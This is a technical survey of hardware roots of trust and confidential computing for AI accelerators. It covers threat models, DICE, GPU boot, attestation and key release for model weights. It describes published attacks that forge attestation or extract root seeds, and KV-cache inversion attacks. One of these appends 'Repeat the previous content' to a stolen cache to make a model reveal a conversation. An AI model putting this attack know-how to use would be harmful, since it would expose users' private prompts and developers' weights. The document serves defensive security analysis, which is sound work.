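# Hardware roots of trust for AI accelerators: protecting model weights and activations while they are in use

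## What is protected, where it sits and from whom

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that everything else relies on to behave correctly. It consists of start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture and a secret that the manufacturer sets in the silicon. In recent AI accelerators (the processors, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, that do the arithmetic of neural networks), the root of trust is the basis for a set of protections called confidential computing. These protections are meant to stop a machine's owner and administrators from reading or altering a model that runs on it, and from reading the text that users send to the model.

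Hardware roots of trust are needed because ordinary encryption doesn't protect data in use. In a technical post on its H100 GPU, NVIDIA says that protection was limited until recently to data at rest, such as a file on a disk, and data in motion, such as a message crossing the internet. Data in use stayed exposed because a processor must normally decrypt numbers before multiplying them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this in principle by allowing arithmetic on encrypted data, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, judge it too slow for serving language models at volume. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, find hardware protection faster and easier to deploy than cryptographic methods. However, its security depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

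### The assets

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. RAND, an American policy research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and anyone who copies them can use the model for their own purposes.

The other assets concern the user more than the developer. They include the prompt (the input text), the output (the text the model returns) and the activations, which are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The model also keeps some intermediate results in the KV cache, which stores a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) so that the model need not recompute them each time it produces a new one.

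Activations and cache entries can reveal the prompt they were computed from. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a standard language model is trained from random parameters for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, different prompts produce different vectors at their last token, so the vector identifies the prompt. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact text from the activations of a single layer, working from left to right. At each position, it appends candidates from the vocabulary one at a time to the tokens found so far, runs the model on each, and keeps the candidate whose activation matches the one observed.

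SipIt works only with the activations at every position and a copy of the model, and an efficient method that starts from the last vector alone is left to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also takes it as settled that a unique answer exists, and treats finding it as the hard part. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also assumes smooth functions. They note that quantization, the rounding of numbers to a few bits, can make two prompts produce the same activations, so the theorem does not strictly cover a model with 4-bit weights.

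That offers little reassurance, because attacks on the KV cache don't depend on the theorem. Luo and colleagues built three. The first uses the fact that a token's value vector is v = xWᵀ, where x is the layer's input for that token and W is a weight matrix, so an attacker who has v and W can solve for x. This requires W to be square and invertible, which it no longer is in the newer model families they name (LLaMA-3, Qwen, DeepSeek). The second, which resembles SipIt, runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and picks the one whose cache entry is closest to the stolen entry. It works at any layer as long as the right token's distance stands out from the rest. In the third, the attacker appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache, and the model outputs the conversation. Luo and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker also has the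 weights, so stealing the weights makes it easier to read users' conversations too.

### One model on its way through a server

A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 60 GB. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives similar figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters and a file size of 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB). The file is larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply because the format uses 4.25 bits for most weights and OpenAI did not quantize the rest in this way.

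The model begins as an encrypted file on a disk or in cloud storage. The file is useless without its key, which is typically only 256 bits long. An attacker who can copy the file needs only the key to recover the weights, so the key is as valuable as the weights.

In a conventional server, software on the central processor (CPU) decrypts the file into CPU memory, leaving 60 GB of plaintext in ordinary memory modules on the motherboard. The weights then cross the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. They usually move by direct memory access, in which the device copies the data without involving the CPU.

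The weights arrive in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the example model fits and leaves about 20 GB for prompts, activations and the KV cache. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs. To produce a token, the compute cores read weights from HBM, multiply them by the activations and add a new entry to the cache. gpt-oss-120b sends each token through only a few of its specialised sub-networks, using 5.1 billion of its parameters, but the next token may need different ones, so the whole 60 GB has to stay in HBM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that code and data must end up in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them.

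Some models run on several accelerators at once, either because they are too large for one or because the operator wants more speed. Each accelerator then holds a share of the weights and exchanges partial results with the others over dedicated links (NVLink, in NVIDIA's machines). These links carry mostly activations while the model is serving requests.

The output travels back over PCIe into CPU memory, and network encryption protects it again only when it leaves the server. The KV cache may also leave the accelerator. According to Luo and colleagues, services almost always store the cache and move it between machines in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of data would take too long. They also report that some services running inside protected hardware deliberately keep the cache outside that hardware to maintain throughput.

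Encryption at rest protects data in storage, and encryption in transit protects it on the way to and from the server, but neither protects it while the server is using it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host operating system, another tenant, or someone with physical access can read the data in use if they have enough privilege.

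### Four properties

"Protected" can mean several things, and a design may provide one without another. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised party can read the data. Integrity means that no unauthorised party can alter the data or the computation without detection. Integrity matters for neural networks because small changes to the weights can have large effects. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which a small amount of noise in the weights dramatically changed a network's predictions.

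Freshness means that data read from memory is the latest version written, not an old copy put back. If every block of memory carries a check value that only the processor can compute, an attacker who cannot forge that value can still record a block with its valid check value and write both back later. The check passes because the block was once genuine. The weights do not change during service, so replay is a greater threat to the KV cache and activations. For weights and firmware, the corresponding threat is rollback, in which someone loads an older release with a known flaw. Freshness is worth separating from integrity because a check value alone protects against forgery but not replay, although Asad and Grunseid, like many others, count resistance to replay as part of integrity.

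Confidential-computing designs do not promise availability, meaning that the service runs when its users need it. Gu and colleagues put it outside the threat model of NVIDIA's GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that an infrastructure operator can always terminate a workload or refuse to schedule it.

### Five adversaries

Lee and colleagues sort attacks on accelerators by whether the attacker can reach components outside the chip, structures on the chip, or the process of designing and making the chip. Two adversaries who need only software come before these three, making five adversaries in order of access.

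1. Another tenant rents time on the same machine and can run only their own programs there. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs have historically lacked isolation that CPUs enforce, so that one program's data could linger in memory for the next program to find. Much depends on how the operator shares the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs without fully separate address spaces, whereas its Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate cores, memory and cache.

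2. The host's administrator controls the server's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, which together with their administrators make up the "host". An intruder who has gained the same rights counts as the same adversary. This person can read unprotected CPU memory at will. As Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, point out, they can also map a victim's GPU memory into a command channel of their own. Gu and colleagues add that they can rewrite the GPU's firmware or reassign the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

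3. Someone who can touch the board, for instance a technician in the data centre, can attach probes to the wiring between chips or pull out a memory module. Memory chips hold their contents for a short while after the power goes, long enough to read them in another machine. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reconstructed deep-learning models by listening to the memory and PCIe buses.

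4. Someone who can open the package can reach the HBM and the wires between it and the processor, place microscopic probes on them, or photograph the chip layer by layer. Volos and colleagues and Gu and colleagues leave this adversary out of scope, on the ground that such attacks are extremely difficult and, the latter add, likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted for a similar reason, considering it secure against "everyday physical attack tools". These are judgements about cost, and a well-funded state may weigh the cost differently from a thief.

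5. A supplier who alters a chip acts before the buyer ever receives it, in a purchased piece of the design, at the factory, or during assembly. Lee and colleagues explain that a hidden circuit can evade testing if it triggers only rarely. Volos and colleagues mention an assembler who slips a hostile die between the GPU and its memory, and exclude that case. It gains weight as more packages combine chiplets, dies made separately and often by different firms.

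The order reflects how much access each attacker has, but another tenant can sometimes do through software what used to require a physical probe. In an attack known as Rowhammer, repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows without any physical contact. Lee and colleagues also describe attackers who measured a chip's power consumption through an ordinary software monitoring interface.

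### Who distrusts whom

NVIDIA describes mutual distrust among the three parties with a stake in the server: the model owner, the infrastructure operator and the user. The model owner fears that the operator will copy the weights. The operator fears that the model owner's software contains malicious code or will break out into the host. The user fears that the operator will read their data during execution and that the model owner will misuse it.

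Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the security of model weights first among its two reasons for pursuing confidential inference. On the user's side, the *Security Model* for a hosted service from Cohere, another model developer, acknowledges that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory.

The number of parties depends on who owns the machines. *OpenPcc* (2026) distinguishes two situations. When a company serves its model from a third party's cloud, the cloud operator can inspect the memory of the company's virtual machine. A company that controls its own servers is both model owner and operator, and it can read every prompt because it controls the hardware and software. Shutting out the host does not by itself protect the user's prompts from the model owner, whose own software handles them inside the protected region. It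 may also make malware a greater concern for the operator, who can't search for it in memory they can't read.

### From CPU enclaves to Hopper

Hardware isolation began on CPUs. Since 2004, Arm has built processors with TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure and a normal world, mainly for mobile devices. Intel's SGX later let a program place part of its code in an enclave that even the operating system cannot read, and AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX extended the idea to entire confidential virtual machines. All of these protections stopped at the CPU. In 2018, Volos and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, proposed Graviton to extend them to GPUs. Graviton's command processor, on the GPU, tracks which program owns which memory, and the driver must go through it instead of managing that memory directly. They had to emulate the new hardware on existing NVIDIA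 GPUs, and measured overheads of 17 to 33%. In *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues note that this left PCIe and GPU memory open to physical attacks. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected that such proposals ignored side channels, which leak information through timing and similar traces. NVIDIA's H100, of the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA opened the mode to selected users in July 2023 and later announced general availability, at first for virtual machines with a single GPU. The mode depends on a root of trust on the chip itself.

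## The hardware root of trust: device identity and verified start-up

When a processor starts, each program can check the next one before running it. No earlier program exists to check the first one, so the manufacturer has to make it impossible to change.

This start-up code is stored in a boot ROM, memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. The root of trust's secret is stored in fuses, tiny elements that can switch from 0 to 1 but not back. Most roots of trust also have a cryptographic engine, which computes hashes and signatures, and protected storage, which holds the keys in use where the main processor cannot read them.

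AMD's server CPUs have all four parts. Their Secure Processor is a small Arm core on the same die as the main cores. It starts before the main cores do, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) examines the Secure Processor in Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, and describes a boot ROM, fuses that hold two 32-byte root seeds, a cryptographic co-processor, and a block of memory inside the co-processor for active keys.

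A root of trust differs from a TPM, a hardware security module and a trusted execution environment. A TPM (trusted platform module) is a standardised component, often a separate chip on the motherboard, that stores the hashes other programs send it and signs them on request. It does not start the processor, so its record can be trusted only if the first program that reports to it can be trusted. A hardware security module is a hardened device in which an organisation keeps its most valuable keys. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD keeps its root signing key in such modules and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. The root signing key stays with AMD, whereas each chip in a customer's server has its own root of trust. A trusted execution environment is the protected region where the customer's program runs. On AMD's CPUs, the Secure Processor creates the encryption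 key for that region and signs reports about it, but the program runs on the main cores.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The root of trust starts the first piece of firmware, which loads the next, and so on up to the driver and the operating system. Someone could substitute altered code at any handover. Secure boot and measured boot both guard against this with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely.

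In secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. The chip can store a hash of the public key instead of the whole key. Shen and Qin found that Milan's public key is stored in flash memory on the motherboard, and that the boot ROM compares the key's hash with a value fixed in the ROM.

Suppose an administrator changes one byte of GPU firmware so that an instruction that blocked access to some memory now allows it. With secure boot, the stage that loads the firmware computes its hash, finds that the signature no longer matches and does not run it. With measured boot, the stage also computes the hash, but writes it to a protected record and starts the altered firmware. The machine runs, but a model owner who sees the unexpected hash in the record can withhold the key to the weights. The loading stage has to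 write the record before it hands over control, because the altered firmware could otherwise report the hash of the genuine file.

Secure boot lets the holder of the signing key decide which code may run, while measured boot records what ran and leaves whoever reads the record to decide whether to accept it. A model owner who will accept only one release needs measurements, because the manufacturer's signature is valid on every release it has signed. Asad and colleagues point out that a measurement establishes what the code is, not how it behaves, so the report will give a correct hash even if the image contains a backdoor.

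### Keys that depend on the firmware

A key has to sign the record, and firmware that obtained that key could sign a false record. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) addresses this by making the key depend on the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the standard, which the group wrote for components without access to a TPM.

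After a reset, only DICE can read the unique device secret (UDS) that the manufacturer put in the chip. It hashes the first firmware to run after it and combines the two values in one of two ways:

CDI = H(UDS || H(firmware))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

H is a hash function, || joins two strings end to end, and HMAC is a kind of hash that also takes a key. The firmware receives the result, the compound device identifier (CDI), as its secret. Before the firmware starts, DICE blocks access to the UDS and erases all traces of it from memory. Manufacturers may use either formula, though HMAC protects the UDS better.

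Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats this step at every later handover. In simplified form:

CDIₙ₊₁ = KDF(CDIₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into another in a way that is infeasible to reverse. In the full version, the hash also covers the configuration, the authority whose signatures the device accepts, the operating mode (such as normal or debug) and an optional hidden value.

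Suppose a device has three pieces of firmware, A, B and C. DICE computes a secret s₁ from the UDS and the hash of A, and passes it to A. A computes s₂ from s₁ and the hash of B, deletes s₁, and passes s₂ to B. B does the same for C, which receives s₃. If someone alters one byte of B, s₁ stays the same because A has not changed, but A computes a different s₂ because the hash of B is different. C then receives a different secret too, although C itself has not changed. The altered B cannot compute the old s₂ because that requires s₁, which A deleted before B started.

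Each secret also seeds a public and private key pair. Each layer's private key signs a certificate for the next layer's public key, and an outside authority certifies the first layer's public key during manufacture. An outsider can follow these certificates from the factory to the running code. The altered B cannot pass as the original because it doesn't have the original's private key.

Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains that if a flaw exposes one layer's secret, patching that layer automatically gives the device new keys. However, data encrypted under the old key would become unreadable after every update. Google therefore defines a second secret for stored data, which is derived without the code and so survives updates. Because this secret does not distinguish good firmware from bad, it works well only with secure boot.

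DICE does not measure itself. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers update the engine through their own secure process and recommends that updates leave the CDI unchanged, so customers cannot detect an update from the device's identity and have to trust the process. The manufacturer may also know the UDS, depending on how the secret got into the chip. One method in Google's profile reduces this risk by having the chip combine at least 256 random bits of its own with at least 256 from the factory.

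Debug ports, which engineers use to inspect a chip's internals, could also expose the secret. The standard requires that any attempt to read the UDS in debug mode either fail or return an unrelated value. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its EPYC platforms that might let a privileged attacker enable an on-chip debug interface, and rated its severity 8.7 out of 10.

### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

NVIDIA does not publish a full specification of how its GPUs start. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the start-up sequence from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, the company's patents and talks, its open-source driver, and their own experiments on an H100. Some steps are therefore better established than others.

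According to the forum post, start-up begins with an external root-of-trust chip, if the board has one, followed by three small processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). The external chip, Microchip's CEC1736, and the FSP's boot ROM both authenticate the FSP's firmware, so altered firmware has to pass two separate checks.

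The driver's code shows how the GSP starts:

1. The driver unpacks two firmware images for the GSP, which come bundled with the driver, and places them in ordinary, unprotected memory.
2. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, together with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies that image and checks its signature. If the check succeeds, the image can run.
4. The first image copies the second into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

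The host can alter both images while they are in unprotected memory, so their integrity depends on the signature checks. Copying each image before checking it also matters, because an attacker could otherwise swap the image between the check and its use.

The later steps are less certain. According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this handover because it happens inside the GPU. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but in the company's patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for deciding which hardware a customer must trust, but estimating the damage from a flaw in one of these processors requires knowing which does what. The driver also suggests that from the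 Blackwell generation onwards SEC2 can start the GSP, which would reverse their start-up order.

The GPU's identity scheme is similar to DICE. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues describe the identity key as accessible only to SEC2 but associate its certificate with the GSP's boot ROM, so it is again unclear how the two processors divide the work.

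### Open designs, separate chips and built-in roots

NVIDIA's design is closed, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes security processors that rival states could use to verify each other's AI chips, and argues that these processors would have to be fully open source and auditable. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two existing open designs for roots of trust.

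OpenTitan, which Google launched with the non-profit lowRISC and other partners, is a complete security processor with its own memory and cryptographic hardware. Its first version is a separate chip. Its key manager, a hardware block, derives keys from a root secret, and Google accepts this block as a derivation function for DICE.

Caliptra is a block designed to be built into other chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* defines the core functions that the main chip of any device in a cloud platform must have. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, and NVIDIA joined later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. Caliptra gives CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre processors an identity, measured boot and attestation, and works alongside the processor's own root of trust. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) show the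 two starting at the same time. Caliptra creates the DICE identity and records measurements that the processor's root of trust sends it. Its fuses include a 512-bit seed for the UDS and 256 bits of "field entropy", random data that an owner can add after the chip leaves the factory. Someone who learned the seed during manufacture would then still lack part of the secret.

An open design lets outsiders find mistakes before a factory makes the ROM permanent. The security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra's ROM and firmware and confirmed that the developers had correctly fixed all the problems in its report. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, so Petrie and colleagues also want the supply chain secured and monitored.

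Roots of trust come in "discrete or integrated forms", according to the Open Compute Project specification quoted in Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). A discrete chip such as the CEC1736 can serve accelerators from different manufacturers, and a customer or server maker can choose it independently of those manufacturers. But its wires run across the board, where someone with physical access can reach them. An integrated root, such as AMD's Secure Processor, keeps those connections inside the chip and can measure internal state directly, but a mistake in its boot ROM remains for the life of the processor. H100 boards with a CEC1736 use both kinds. In packages made of several dies, designers can also give the root of trust its own chiplet or place it in the interposer.

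### Signed firmware with a flaw

Secure boot establishes who released firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from November and December 2025 for a flaw in the firmware behind its confidential virtual machines. The flaw affected several generations of EPYC processors. The signature check itself can also be faulty. AMD reported that the ROM in its CPUs did not properly verify signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions, so an administrator might be able to load malicious microcode.

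Secure boot alone does not stop a rollback to a flawed firmware release, because the old release's signature remains valid after the flaw is fixed. A chip can prevent rollbacks by storing a minimum version number in fuses and refusing to load anything older. Shen and Qin found that AMD's Milan has no such protection for the first firmware that its boot ROM loads. AMD relies instead on signing keys that depend on the firmware's version.

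Earlier AMD processors signed attestation reports with one fixed key, whatever firmware they ran. An attacker could reinstall a flawed release, extract the key and sign reports that claimed any version at all. With SEV-SNP, the confidential-computing system that Milan introduced, AMD replaced this with a versioned key (VCEK). The boot ROM starts from a root seed in the fuses, which corresponds to version 255, the highest possible, and hashes its way down:

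s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware with security version v receives a secret computed from sᵥ, the value for that version in a hash chain. AMD runs a similar chain for each later layer of firmware and then for the CPU's microcode, and the signing key depends on all of them. Code at version 11 can compute the value for version 10 with a single hash, but code at version 10 would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. If a model owner insists on version 11 or later, a machine that has gone back to version 10 cannot produce an acceptable signature. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older values. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD needs time after an update to publish certificates for the new key, and until then the machine can go on signing with the old one.

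To derive a key, AMD's scheme uses a version number that AMD assigns, whereas DICE uses a hash of the code itself. Two AMD releases with the same number share a key, so the scheme protects against a flawed release only if AMD raises the number when it fixes the flaw. DICE gives every release a different key, but newer firmware cannot derive an older release's key from its own.

### When the root secret leaks

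Versioned keys remain secure when an attacker takes over old firmware, as long as the root seed stays secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting that seed from a Milan processor. Their attack requires full control of the host, including the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds the firmware, but no physical tampering.

The first stage, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the boot ROM handles encrypted firmware. It lets an attacker run their own code on the Secure Processor after reinstalling an old release. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details and raised the firmware's version number in response. That defence worked as intended, because code running this way received only the secret for the lowest version. The second stage, BadFuse, recovered the 256-bit root seed itself, which was possible because the hardware stopped firmware from reading the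 secret fuses but not from writing to them.

Anyone who has the root seed can compute the chip's signing key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, and can forge an attestation report for any of them. A firmware update cannot restore trust in that chip, because the new version's secret is derived from the same seed. In DICE, patching a layer does replace a leaked layer secret, because the new one is derived from the secret below it, which the attacker does not have. If the UDS itself has leaked, the attacker can derive the new layer secret too. Each Milan chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to extract each one separately, but a single seed is enough to deceive a customer who accepts any genuine Milan processor.

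AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) classes the first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy. That answer is fair for a company that runs its own servers and keeps them up to date, but much weaker for confidential computing, where the host may be the attacker. Milan's boot ROM still accepts the old release, so a hostile host could install it, extract the seed and then return to the latest firmware.

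AMD lists three product lines as affected by MilanLaunchy: the EPYC 7003 series, the EPYC 7003 Embedded series and the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX series for workstations. Shen and Qin tested an EPYC 7413, which is in the EPYC 7003 series. The Threadripper processors have no versioned key, so the danger for them is malicious start-up code, not forged reports. AMD's Zen 1, Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations check encrypted firmware differently and resist the first stage of the attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the missing write protection only on Milan, so later processors may or may not have the same flaw. Researchers had already extracted seeds from Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors in 2021 by disturbing their supply voltage, but that required physical access.

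For future designs, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the secret fuses and auditing boot ROM code more closely. They also suggest adding firmware measurements to the key derivation, as DICE does. AMD could then no longer sign as an older version or ship several releases under one version number.

The leak matters for accelerators because NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. If an attacker forges the CPU's report, a model owner may send the key for the weights to a machine whose host can read its memory, even if the GPU's root of trust is sound. Gu and colleagues tested their H100 with an EPYC 9634, a Zen 4 processor, so the first stage of the attack would not have worked on their machine.

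## Attestation and the release of keys to model weights

After start-up, a machine holds a signing key and a record of the firmware and software it has loaded. A model owner elsewhere can rely on that record only if the machine signs it and sends it to someone who knows what it should contain, a process called remote attestation. When a model runs on somebody else's server, a service called a key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights only if attestation succeeds.

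### From the challenge to the key

Suppose the 60 GB example model is already on the server as an encrypted file, and a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the CPU protects from the host, is waiting to load it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the key reaches the CVM under the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, give the details of the CPU's part for Intel's TDX. Put together, a release goes like this:

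1. The program in the CVM asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once. A report that contains it cannot be an old one.
2. The program creates a key pair for transport. It puts the challenge and the public key, or a hash of both, into a field of the CPU's report that software may fill as it likes. On TDX this field holds 64 bytes.
3. The CPU adds its measurements: on TDX, one value for the CVM's initial state and four registers for what the CVM loaded afterwards. Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same machine, signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.
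4. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The broker checks the certificates, their revocation status, the signatures and the challenge, and compares the measurements with those the model owner accepts.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weight key with the public transport key. The host carries the message but cannot open it, because the private half exists only in the CVM's protected memory. A single mismatch means no key.

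Gu and colleagues intercepted calls in NVIDIA's attestation tools and driver to trace an H100 GPU's part in attestation. A verifier program inside the CVM first collects a chain of five certificates. The lowest is the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the key that signs the GPU's reports. The fused identity key signs the attestation certificate and has its own certificate, the device identity certificate. The next three up the chain are the provisioner certificate, the model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate.

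The verifier gets the lower two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a whole false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses a local copy. It also checks NVIDIA's online status service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

Next the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record has the hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration, along with its size and format. Separate metadata identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference integrity manifests, signed files in which NVIDIA lists the hashes it expects. The manifests come with certificates too, and the verifier again uses its own copy of the root certificate.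 It then compares the report with the manifests, and if every record has an allowed value, the user can switch the GPU's confidential mode to its READY state.

A verifier inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is only as trustworthy as the CVM, so a remote model owner has little reason to trust its result for the GPU without the CPU's attestation report on the CVM. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements.

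### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that the measurements were signed with a key certified by the manufacturer, and the challenge proves that they were signed recently. Together, they don't establish most of what a model owner wants to know.

An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can produce signatures that look the same as the hardware's own, as Help Net Security points out in its account of OPAQUE's standard. Shen and Qin obtained such a key on AMD's Milan with BadFuse. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation key in main memory, so the TEE.fail attack could reach it with a device on the memory bus and forge reports.

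An attestation report can also be false even when its signer is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that needs no physical access. Motherboard firmware, which the host controls, is supposed to lock the settings that route memory traffic inside AMD's processors. Malicious firmware leaves them unlocked and diverts the Secure Processor's writes, so the table that controls access to each page of memory is never set up correctly. The processor still reports that it has set up its protections. The host can then read and change the CVM's memory, and obtain a report that identifies a malicious image as a trusted one.

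The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors, and AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. A model owner can block this attack by requiring patched firmware, but that rule works only for flaws already found. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes another way to fake AMD's signed report, available to a host that controls both the hypervisor and the BIOS.

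An accurate attestation report can still describe flawed software, because a hash only identifies the code. An intruder who exploits a flaw while the server is running can change the program's memory without changing the measurement taken at launch.

The age of a report therefore matters. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests. But the report is evidence only of the machine's state at the time of attestation. In one version of Fabricked, the host waits until attestation is over and then switches on a debug mode that lets it decrypt the CVM's memory, without the software inside the CVM detecting the change.

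How much repeating the check helps depends on the processor. TDX has four runtime registers that can record software the CVM loads after launch. AMD's SEV-SNP has no comparable registers, according to Rezabek and colleagues, so a new report mostly repeats the launch measurement, though it also shows that the machine can still sign. On either processor, an attack that leaves no trace in the measurements will pass the second check as well as the first. If the machine is no longer trusted, the broker can refuse its next request for a key, but it can't take back weights that someone has already copied.

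### Who decides which measurements are acceptable

NVIDIA decides which versions of the GPU's firmware and driver are acceptable. It issues the certificates, signs the manifests and runs the revocation service. A model owner can set stricter rules, such as refusing an older driver, but has no independent source for the expected hashes.

Someone else has to supply the reference values for the software inside the CVM. A model owner who builds the inference server can compute its hash and give it to the broker. But a user can't confirm from the operator's hash that the server doesn't store prompts, because the hash shows only that the operator is running the software it chose.

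Reproducible builds let that user check the code behind the measurement. If the developer publishes the source code and a build process that always yields the same file, anyone can read the code, build it and compute the measurement. A single closed-source component can prevent this. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of the paravisor, a layer of software that some clouds place between the CVM's operating system and the hypervisor. Before Microsoft introduced the open-source OpenHCL, customers of its Azure cloud couldn't rebuild the paravisor to obtain the expected checksum. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, asks providers to make remote attestation cover the entire trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

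A public log addresses a different risk, that an operator prepares a special software release for one victim. For Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's device, Apple records the measurement of every production release in an append-only log. The user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear there. Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can compare them with the log. A logged release may still contain a backdoor, but Apple can't use it without leaving a public record of the release.

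Companies can also delegate the appraisal of a machine. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes a host whose customers receive a token that Intel signs after appraising the machine. The appraiser is then independent of the host but not of the manufacturer, because Intel also makes the processor. DigiCert, which sells certificates, has begun to validate systems in Google's cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). Both services still require trust in the chip.

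Anyone who can edit the broker's list of acceptable measurements can release the weights by adding the hash of a program they control. One defence is to measure the policy too. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes such a design for certificate authorities, in which a measured program applies a specific policy and a hash of that policy accompanies the evidence.

### Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's

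Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU do not prove to a broker that the two chips are in the same server. A host could run a genuine CVM, connect it to a GPU whose confidential mode is off, and submit a report from a properly configured GPU in another machine. Every signature would be valid, but the CVM would send the weights to a GPU whose memory the host can read.

Putting the same challenge into both reports doesn't prevent this, because the host can forward the challenge to the other machine. The challenge shows only that both reports are recent. The software in the CVM has to connect the two reports. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the driver in the CVM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU through SPDM, a standard protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other and agree on keys. Checking that the GPU in that session also signed the GPU report prevents the host from substituting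 a report from another machine. The CPU's report shows that the CVM is running the genuine driver and verifier, which will refuse to continue if the check fails.

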